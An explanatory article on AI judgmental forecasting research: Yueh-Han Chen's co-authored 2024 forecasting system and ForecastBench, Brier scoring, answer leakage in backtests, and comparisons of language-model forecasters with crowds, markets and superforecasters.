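# Yueh-Han Chen's forecasting research and the debate over whether AI can predict events

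## How Chen and colleagues built a language-model forecaster

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of events by weighing evidence rather than fitting a statistical model to a data series. For example, an analyst might read the news, consider how often similar governments fall, and put the chance of a collapse before June at 30%. Statistical methods work well when data are plentiful and the future resembles the past. In much of politics, war and technology, neither condition holds, so people have had to rely on judgment, which is slow and expensive. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been testing whether language models can do this kind of forecasting.

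Yueh-Han Chen, who publishes as Chen Yueh-Han, co-wrote two papers that shaped research on AI forecasting. Chen was a joint first author of the first, a 2024 paper on a forecasting system, written at UC Berkeley with Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and Jacob Steinhardt. The second introduced ForecastBench, a benchmark made only of questions whose answers nobody yet knows. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists the paper under 2025. Chen has since moved to New York University as a graduate researcher and taken up other subjects, including AI agents that do alignment research, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

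### Questions, crowds and the Brier score

A forecasting question needs a written rule for deciding its outcome, and it resolves when the outcome is settled under that rule. One question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked whether SpaceX's Starship would achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023. The rule required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power, and the question resolved "yes" on 20 April.

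While a question is open, users submit probabilities and the platform combines them into a crowd forecast. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, where people bet on outcomes, the market price serves as the crowd forecast. Crowd forecasts are hard to beat, and Metaculus found that pooling all its forecasters gave better results than pooling only the best five, ten or thirty. A superforecaster is an individual with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

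Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so that a calibrated forecaster's 70% events occur about 70% of the time. On its own it is cheap. Anyone who knows that 37% of questions resolve "yes" can answer 37% to all of them and be calibrated, while telling nobody anything about any particular question. Forecasters therefore use a measure that also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

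(*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score also makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of an event is *p*, a forecast of *f* costs on average

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 averages 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

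A language model's knowledge cut-off is the date when its training data is supposed to end. The cut-off lets researchers test the model on questions that have already resolved, as long as those questions opened after that date.

### From question to probability

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested their system on 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms, all opened after 1 June 2023. They first tried 14 language models on these questions without giving them any news. Most scored around 0.25 or worse. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-Preview, scored 0.208, only slightly better than the 0.22 a forecaster would have scored by always giving the rate at which each platform's questions resolve "yes".

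Their remedy was a scaffold, a program around the model that runs searches, prompts it and combines its answers. The program first has GPT-4 write search queries using two prompts. One asks for queries directly, and the other has the model break the question into sub-questions first, because the researchers noticed that direct queries missed things a careful forecaster would look up. For an election, direct queries lead to polls, while sub-questions also lead to campaign finances and economic indicators. The program sends the queries to two news services, NewsCatcher and Google News, and collects up to ten articles for each, none dated after the day on which the model is supposed to be forecasting.

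Many of the retrieved articles are irrelevant, so a cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, rates each one from 1 to 6 based on its headline and first 250 words, and the program drops those rated 3 or below. Using only the opening saves about 70% of the cost but lowers the quality of the filtering. In a test on 169 articles, using GPT-4's ratings of the full texts as the standard, the filter kept 73% of the relevant articles, and 65% of the articles it kept were relevant. GPT-3.5-Turbo then summarizes each remaining article in 100 words or fewer, with the forecasting question included in the prompt so that the summary keeps the relevant details. The forecasting models receive the 15 most relevant summaries.

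The researchers wrote 15 candidate prompts for the forecast itself and kept the ones that scored best on a separate set of validation questions. The best prompt tells the model to restate and expand the question, list reasons for "no" and then for "yes", rate the strength of each, and write down a first probability. The model then considers whether it has been over- or underconfident and how often such events happen before giving a final number. The researchers included these steps because they had seen unaided models misread questions and overstate their confidence.

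This stage produces six forecasts, three from GPT-4-1106-Preview using the three best prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) for forecasting. The program combines them with the researchers' own version of a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of an outlier by halving the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and spreading the difference over the others. If the forecasts are 10%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 80%, a plain average gives 25% and the trimmed mean just under 20%. On the validation questions, the trimmed mean was only slightly better than the plain average, scoring 0.1649 against 0.1656. Asking another language model to produce a final forecast from all six answers scored 0.1691, which was worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, 0.1676.

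### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

Few people have written down good reasoning behind good forecasts, which makes it hard to fine-tune a model to reason about the future. Halawi and colleagues therefore generated their own examples. They ran the system on questions that had resolved before June 2023, varying the prompts and articles, and had both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 write answers. This produced 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a probability, and they kept 13,253 of them.

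The researchers kept a forecast only if it scored better than the crowd had on the same question at the same date, which gave them a proxy for quality without grading the arguments. But on any single question, the boldest forecast on the right side always scores best. If the crowd stood at 70% and the event happened, an answer of 99% beats the crowd by more than an answer of 80% does, and a model trained on many such answers would learn overconfidence. So the researchers also discarded every forecast more than 15 percentage points away from the crowd's, which removes the 99% and keeps the 80%. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's, so in this example the model would train on a target of 75%.

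They also left the step-by-step instructions out of the training inputs so that the model would learn which reasoning to use for each question. In one of their examples, the fine-tuned model drew up a decision tree without being told to when asked whether Israel would openly attack Iran before 2024. Because their budget was limited, they trained on only the 6,000 most recent of the 13,253 examples.

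Because of these precautions, the model learns how confident to be partly from human forecasters. The crowd's forecast makes up half of every target probability in its training, although the finished system does not receive the crowd's forecast when it answers a question. The method also discards every large disagreement with the crowd, so it is a poor way to teach a model to recognize when the crowd is badly wrong.

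### The scores, and where they came from

On the 914 test questions, the system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. The best unaided model scored 0.208, so the scaffold and training together closed about half of the gap to the crowd. The remaining gap of 0.03 is not small. If the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right, the system's typical error would be about 17 percentage points by the formula above.

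| Platform | Test questions | System | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 275 | 0.134 | 0.104 |
| Polymarket | 300 | 0.172 | 0.127 |
| Manifold | 297 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Good Judgment Open | 38 | 0.193 | 0.157 |
| All, including INFER | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 |

The crowd beat the system on four of the five platforms. The fifth, INFER, supplied only four test questions, too few to support a conclusion. Because questions differ in difficulty, a Brier score means little without another forecaster's score on the same questions. The system's score on Metaculus, for example, is much better than the Manifold crowd's score on Manifold, but that doesn't show which of them forecasts better.

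The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the fine-tuned model, the score rose to 0.186 (higher is worse). Without news retrieval as well, it rose to 0.206, close to the unaided model's 0.208. Measured in that order, retrieval accounted for most of the total improvement (0.020 of 0.029), while fine-tuning accounted for 0.007 and everything else, including the elaborate reasoning prompt, for about 0.002. Fine-tuning the weaker GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 made almost no difference (0.183 against 0.182).

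A weaker forecaster can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Halawi and colleagues averaged the system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. The average scored 0.146, slightly better than the crowd's 0.149. The gain is about the size of the standard errors on the scores, so it is only suggestive.

### What "human-level" meant

In the paper's title, approaching "human level" means approaching the accuracy of a crowd of platform users. This standard is demanding in that a crowd usually beats the individuals in it, but the researchers did not test superforecasters.

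The system did beat the crowd in one setting. On the validation questions, it had done relatively well when the crowd was unsure, the question was young, and there was plenty of news. So on the test questions the researchers tried letting it forecast only when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the forecasting date was one of the first three of five, and there were at least five relevant articles. On the 22% of forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 against the crowd's 0.247.

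The system beat the crowd only narrowly. Both scores are close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn, so neither set of forecasts was very informative on these questions. The researchers put the margin at more than 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two, and they warn that their standard errors are probably too small because repeated forecasts on one question are not independent. The selection rule is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such a system. It requires the crowd's forecast to decide when to trust the system, so it cannot help with questions that no crowd has considered, where an automated forecaster would be most useful.

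If the system matched the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure, it must have done worse on questions where the crowd was confident. One published example asked whether Kevin McCarthy, recently removed as Speaker, would resign from the US House of Representatives by 30 November 2023. On the last day, the system had articles stating that he had announced nothing, yet it put the probability at 20%, while the crowd put it at 1%. He did not resign, so the system's Brier score was 0.04 and the crowd's was 0.0001 (lower is better). Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training teaches models to hedge, but they did not test this. Their filter, which selected training examples from forecasts that beat the crowd, probably did not help either. When the crowd gave 1% to an event that did not happen, only an answer below 1% could beat it, so such questions can seldom have supplied a training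 example.

### How builders work in 2026

The 2024 system is now outdated, but newer forecasters still have a research phase, a prediction phase, and some way of combining several answers. The biggest change is in the models themselves. Metaculus, which runs tournaments for forecasting bots, found that the choice of base model explained more of the difference between good and bad bots than anything else did in its first four quarterly contests. It estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of model progress. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a bare version by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, which measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than others on the same questions. Base models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly six months to a year of model progress. Some of it is presumably luck, because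 the five bots were picked after the results were in.

Search has also changed since the 2024 program, which wrote all its queries before reading anything. The system that Alur, Stadie and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025) uses several agents that work separately, each reading the results of one search before choosing the next. On ForecastBench questions, a model without search scored 0.123. With the better of two search services, one round of prepared queries improved that to 0.117, and repeated search improved it to 0.114. With the other service, repeated search reached only 0.118, about the same as one round of queries with the better service.

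Bridgewater's team also ran into the familiar problem that a language model asked to merge several forecasts gives too much weight to outliers. They instead used a supervising agent that looks for points on which the forecasts disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and only then produces a number. This approach may not carry over to other systems. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a version in preliminary runs and got worse results than from simple averaging. After every search, Murphy's own agent updates a note of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. The notes improved forecasts with two of Google's Gemini models but had no clear effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

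For hedging, builders now have a standard correction, Platt scaling. It takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a constant *a*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result back into a probability:

log-odds(new) = *a* × log-odds(old) + *b*

The builder fits both constants on questions that have already resolved. If *a* is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, for instance, the odds are squared, so a 20% forecast (odds of 1 to 4) becomes about 6% (1 to 16), while a 50% forecast doesn't change. Alur and colleagues found this sort of correction more dependable than telling the model to give bolder forecasts. Metaculus found that it improved tournament bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. The correction may help less as models improve. Murphy saw small gains with one model, Kimi K2.5, and no clear overall gain with the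 stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correction fitted to a model that hedges would also worsen the forecasts of one that no longer does.

Training has changed the most since the 2024 system. Halawi and colleagues avoided training directly on outcomes because they feared it would ruin calibration, and used crowd forecasts as a guide instead. Later groups use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a resolved question and the training program scores each against what happened, then adjusts the model's weights to favour the better attempts. This method doesn't require crowd forecasts. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters this way and reported that it matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was much better calibrated.

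The method needs far more questions than people write for forecasting platforms. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated their questions from news articles. A language model turned about 248,000 articles into some 745,000 candidate questions, and strict filtering left 52,183. In the unfiltered set, 40% of the questions contained their own answers, and training on that set could make the model worse.

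They also found a weakness in the Brier score as a training target. Their questions had open-ended answers, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, and the model had to give both an answer and its confidence in it. When trained on the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence on 40% of questions. The low confidence was appropriate, but the answers were useless. The score penalizes inaccurate confidence but gives almost no reward for attempting a hard question when the answer is likely to be wrong. Adding a reward for correct answers fixed the problem, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, was competitive with models of more than 100 billion parameters.

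In March 2026, Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, reported in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that it had applied reinforcement learning to a larger model with a full scaffold. It trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions, using the Brier score as the reward. On a Metaculus scale where constant 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research phase and prediction tools, the same training added only 3 points and the trained model still scored below the untrained model that had them, so reading the news first mattered more than training, as it had in 2024.

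The trained model was also useful in combination with other models. The 2024 system drew all six of its forecasts from two versions of GPT-4, which are likely to make similar mistakes. The best mixture of five forecasts that Mantic found had two from its own fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini and GPT-5 made such similar predictions that either could be removed with little loss of accuracy. Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model were the hardest to replace, because they were accurate and tended to be wrong on different questions.

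## Testing a forecaster without leaking the answers

Most published accuracy figures for AI forecasters come from backtests, in which researchers take questions that have already resolved, try to limit the model to what people knew at some earlier date, and compare its forecasts with the outcomes. In a prospective test, the model forecasts before anyone knows the answers. This can take months or years, so builders rely on backtests to compare designs quickly. However, backtests are vulnerable to leakage, which is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster.

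### How answers leak

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three such routes. One is training data from after the stated knowledge cut-off. OpenAI gave a cut-off of October 2023 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no information about later events. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date and city for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The example isn't conclusive, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October and the model may have guessed the date. But developers publish cut-offs to warn users about stale answers, and some may not account for user feedback collected later, so the model's release date is a much safer limit.

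Answers can also leak through search, even when the search engine has a date filter. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. Leaks through search ranking are harder to catch. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page is that old, a present-day search engine ranks the pages using what people now consider important. Removing articles that mention later events helps, but it can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The original version of an updated page may have pointed towards the wrong outcome, and a forecaster working at the time would have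 had to deal with that evidence.

The third way answers can leak is through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer has to be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a "yes" could not have resolved yet. A model that realizes it is in a backtest can work this out without knowing she died. Questions that researchers write from old news articles have a similar problem, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answers would be known by the time of the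 test, whatever the outcome.

### How the 2024 system simulated the past

Halawi and colleagues had their system forecast each question as of up to five past dates, which they set with this formula, where *k* runs from 1 to 5:

date(*k*) = begin + (close − begin − 1)^(*k*/5)

For a question open for 70 days, the number in brackets is 69, so the dates fall on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. They cluster near the start because questions often attract the most activity soon after opening, and some questions close long after the outcome becomes clear.

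The formula uses the closing date because the resolution date would give away information. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a deadline, and these can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". Suppose the event in the 70-day question happens on day 20. If the formula used the resolution date, the forecasts would fall on about days 2, 3, 6, 11 and 19. A similar question on which nothing happened would have forecasts running to day 69, so the timing of the forecasts would be related to the answer. With the closing date, both questions start with the same schedule, and the researchers drop any dates after the resolution, which here means days 30 and 69. On average they kept 86% of the dates. Dropping the others does little harm, because a forecast dated day 30 reveals only that the event hadn't happened by then, which someone forecasting that day would have known anyway.

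This procedure protected best against leakage from training data. The newer of the two GPT-4 models had a cut-off of April 2023, at least a month before any test question opened. The researchers also asked their models about 20 major events from June to September 2023, and every reply was either made up or some form of "I don't know". That is reassuring, but GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that such denials are weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the events.

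Answers could still leak in the other two ways. The system relied on the publication dates given by its two news services to keep out later articles. Those services' search engines could still have used later information to rank old articles. Halawi and colleagues also included questions that had resolved by January 2024 but could have stayed open for years. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only as "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset were of this kind.

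These leaks probably don't change the paper's main result. If the system had scored a perfect 0 instead of 0.25 on 3.8% of the questions, its overall score would have improved by less than 0.01. Leakage makes a system look better than it is, yet this one still trailed the crowd by 0.03. The leaks cast the most doubt on its win over the crowd on selected questions, where the margin was only 0.007.

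### Claims of matching or beating people

Four other papers from 2024 and 2025 reported accuracy equal to or better than that of strong human forecasters. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) used the median forecast of 12 language models. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Jonathan Chen, not Yueh-Han Chen, 2024) used GPT-4o agents with a search tool and a Python interpreter. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, 2024) used GPT-4o with two prompts and basic search. The fourth paper is Alur and colleagues' report on Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster.

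| Paper | Questions | AI score | Human score | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | No significant difference | 0.19 (crowd) | Prospective |
| Hsieh and colleagues | 201 | 0.169 | 0.172 (market) | Backtest |
| Phan and colleagues | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 (crowd) | Backtest |
| Alur and colleagues, main test | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecasters) | Backtest |
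| Alur and colleagues, live test | 64 | 0.1002 | 0.1111 (market) | Prospective |

The best-known criticism of the first three is FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, from September 2024. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems, and it disclosed that much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems could forecast this well.

Schoenegger and colleagues avoided leakage by using questions from a live tournament, but they had only 31 of them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a later study of the same approach, describes the result as a statistical tie between the models and a crowd of 925 people. With so few questions, a tie is easy to get. FutureSearch points out that the researchers treated two Brier scores as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.081. By that standard, someone who answered 50% to every question and scored 0.25 would also have matched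 the crowd's 0.19. Nine of the 12 models also had no internet access, so the median forecast usually missed recent news. These problems don't show that the models were worse than the crowd, but the test was too small to show that they were as good.

Hsieh and colleagues collected their questions and the crowd's forecasts from the prediction market Manifold on 15 April 2024. They limited Google searches to earlier dates but did not say when they ran the agents. They must have done so at least four weeks later, because the agents used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May. The last questions were due to resolve on 15 May, so the test was a backtest, and it depended on the kind of date filter that Paleka and colleagues found unreliable. The median of three runs beat the market by only 0.003, and a single run scored 0.180, worse than the market. Manifold may also be a weak standard, since FutureSearch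 cites a 2023 comparison in which Metaculus clearly beat it on the same questions.

Phan and colleagues' system beat the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts with Platt scaling, which corrects for hedging. They did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. Before recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Its final lead of 0.0018 is smaller than the standard error of 0.003 that Halawi and colleagues reported on a test set five times as large. Phan's team filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, but Halawi could not reproduce the result on a different set of questions and raised doubts about GPT-4o's cut-off.

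The AIA Forecaster has the best evidence of the four. Alur and colleagues used a language model to flag search results that revealed later information, checked 502 results by hand, and estimated that about 1.65% of all results leaked. Removing every flagged result worsened the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags gave 0.1166. These scores are for a version without the supervising agent or recalibration, but a shift of that size would not erase the full system's lead of 0.0034. They also answered the objection about recalibration by applying Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts. The AIA Forecaster still scored better, even at the setting that gave the superforecasters their best score.

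Some doubt remains because the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the hand-checked sample, and checking the content of each result cannot reveal whether the search engine used later knowledge to rank old pages. The lead is also too small to be statistically significant, and Alur and colleagues claim only that the system is indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The live test ruled out leakage, but it compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters, and covered only markets that closed between mid-August and 26 August 2025. Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to separate the two scores. In their larger backtest, with 1,610 forecasts on 322 actively traded markets, the system scored worse than the market (0.126 to 0.111, where lower is better). The live result therefore suggests that the system is competitive with markets but doesn't establish that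 it beats them.

### Measuring leakage

If researchers could stop a model from using what it learned in training about past events, they could backtest it on decades of old questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction was enough to do this. They gave nine models about 475 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's training cut-off, and the rest had resolved after every cut-off. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the old and new questions, but only a third of the gap on politics questions.

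Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the leak. More than 98% of the reasoning the researchers checked did not mention anything after the date, yet the forecasts on old questions were still too good. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events slightly less often but had larger gaps.

Old questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the cut-off of DeepSeek-V3.2 and after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. That makes memory a much more likely explanation than easier questions.

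A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 relative to the crowd. A model's information goes out of date after its cut-off, so its scores can fall over time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that it is impossible to tell this effect from leakage using scores alone.

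They also work out how much a partial leak matters. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the original, and because the Brier score squares the error:

leaked score = (1 − *w*)² × honest score

If a model with no leaked information gives a 40% chance to an event that happened, its score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09. That is three quarters of the improvement the model would get from knowing the outcome for certain, so even a vague memory of the outcome can make its score misleading.

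Zhang and Stadie measure leakage by looking for a sudden jump in a model's scores at its cut-off, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or by comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. Where the second method gives an estimate for the whole backtest, they add it back to the Brier score. To test their methods, they planted leaks by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, with the outcomes removed from one copy's documents. The copies scored about the same on questions with no planted documents, but the copy that had seen the outcomes scored 0.063 better on questions with 64 documents each.

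Among commercial models, they found one sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cut-off in December 2025, though only 60 questions fell on one side of that date. Five models that looked suspicious on the usual before-and-after check showed no significant leakage. But these tests could easily miss effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1, so they can't settle the claims based on the three backtested leads in the table above, which are all under 0.004.

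Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured leakage through search. Their program splits a model's explanation into separate claims, finds out when each became public, and weights each by how much it affected the forecast. They tested 827 ForecastBench questions that had resolved after the models' cut-offs, so any leak had to come from search. Even with a date filter, information from after the forecasting date accounted for 17% to 19% of the weight behind the forecasts, compared with less than 1% without search.

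This is much higher than the 1.65% that Alur and colleagues found, but their figure measures something different, a share of search results, and the two teams used different search systems. Even a few leaked results can greatly affect a forecast. Zhang and colleagues reduced the leaked share to 3–4% with a supervising program that checked each claim's date, searched again when it found a problem, and based the final forecast only on claims that passed.

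### ForecastBench's timetable

The other solution is to ask only about the future. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that does this automatically. Yueh-Han Chen was again a joint first author, this time with Ezra Karger and Houtan Bastani of the Forecasting Research Institute.

The benchmark starts with a bank of questions, which a program updates every night. Four of the bank's nine sources are forecasting platforms and prediction markets, which supply the "market questions": Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other five are regularly updated data sources: the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia, and ACLED, which records armed conflict and protests. The program uses templates to turn their data into "dataset questions", such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%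 by a certain date. It also removes questions that have resolved or are badly written.

Every two weeks, the program draws a new set of questions, with equal numbers from each source. Without that balance, ACLED could dominate the set, since it supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in the original bank. The program draws the set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters when a round includes them. AI teams receive it 24 hours before the deadline. The original rounds had 1,000 questions, half of them about combinations of two events, partly so that nobody could answer them all by hand in a day. ForecastBench has since reduced the number to 500.

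For each dataset question, the forecaster gives a probability for each of eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead, so the first results arrive after a week. For a market question, it gives one probability that the question will resolve "yes", and some of these questions stay open for years.

Karger and colleagues score slow market questions provisionally. Until a question resolves, its score is the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's crowd forecast. If a model says 60% and the market is at 70%, the provisional score is 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, the final score is 0.36. Provisional scoring keeps early rankings from depending only on questions that resolved quickly, which lean towards "yes" among questions about deadlines. But it also rewards agreement with the crowd, so a model that is right when the crowd is wrong scores badly until the crowd changes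 its mind or the question resolves.

A forecast submitted to ForecastBench on time cannot benefit from leaked outcomes, because the outcomes don't exist yet. That protection ends once the round is over. The AIA Forecaster's main result used ForecastBench questions, but its developers ran the forecaster on old rounds after many of the answers were known, so the test was a backtest.

Testing a forecaster on future events is slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new entrant, when only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts have come due. The ten-year forecasts from the first rounds in 2024 will resolve in 2034, long after developers have replaced the models that made them. A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a search program this week still needs a backtest.

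Some problems remain even when nobody knows the answers yet. A model with internet access can look up the current market price and submit it as its own forecast. A forecaster can also gamble on one event that affects many questions. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster who assumed one winner had a good chance of beating a more careful rival who allowed for both, so a high ranking from that period could have reflected a lucky gamble rather than skill. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates. ForecastBench's regular rounds help with this, although a single election can still affect every round in the months before it.

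## Comparing AI forecasts with crowds, markets and superforecasters

How good an AI forecaster looks depends on whether it is compared with a member of the public, the median of a crowd, a market price, one expert or a team of experts. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots, a Claude model with a news search, entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, it came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

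### ForecastBench's human baseline

ForecastBench compares AI with people using two surveys from 2024. Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from the benchmark and recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that finds survey participants. Each person spent an hour on 20 of the questions, and each question received an average of 49 forecasts. The researchers also gave 20 questions each to 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and could answer more. Each question received an average of eight forecasts from this group. The researchers scored each group's median forecast.

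| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), with freeze values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Same model, without freeze values | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001). The public tied with it overall, doing worse on dataset questions and better on market questions.

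A freeze value is the market price or data value that ForecastBench supplies with a question, usually recorded ten days before forecasts are due. Without freeze values, the best model in 2024 did just as well on dataset questions but much worse on market questions. So a good part of its performance on market questions came from the crowd's own forecast.

### Ranking forecasters who answered different questions

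The superforecasters answered questions only in 2024, while AI systems get new ones every two weeks. To compare the two groups, ForecastBench uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger introduced in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025.

For dataset questions, a statistical model treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general level and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the forecasts together. Suppose superforecasters beat an older AI model by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats the same older model by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The method would rank the superforecasters and the new system as equals, although they never answered the same question. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training cut-off, so in practice the comparison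 has to run through several models in turn, and errors can build up along the way.

For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post by a pseudonymous author, used the benchmark's public code and data to work through the calculation as it stood in August 2026. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions, on which they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003:

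0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then adds a constant, which is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of market questions:

−0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

Finally, it converts the result to an index on which higher is better:

100 × (1 − √0.0596) ≈ 75.6

The leading AI system, made by Cassi AI, scored 76.6 on an index where perfect foresight earns 100 and constant forecasts of 50% earn 50. A forecaster who always gave the correct outcome a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

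The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their edge over the market was still −0.0173. The index fell because the constant had risen by about 37%, as the pool of questions had become harder for the market to predict. Comparing Cassi's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would therefore wrongly suggest that Cassi was behind.

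### From a clear gap to probable parity

In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

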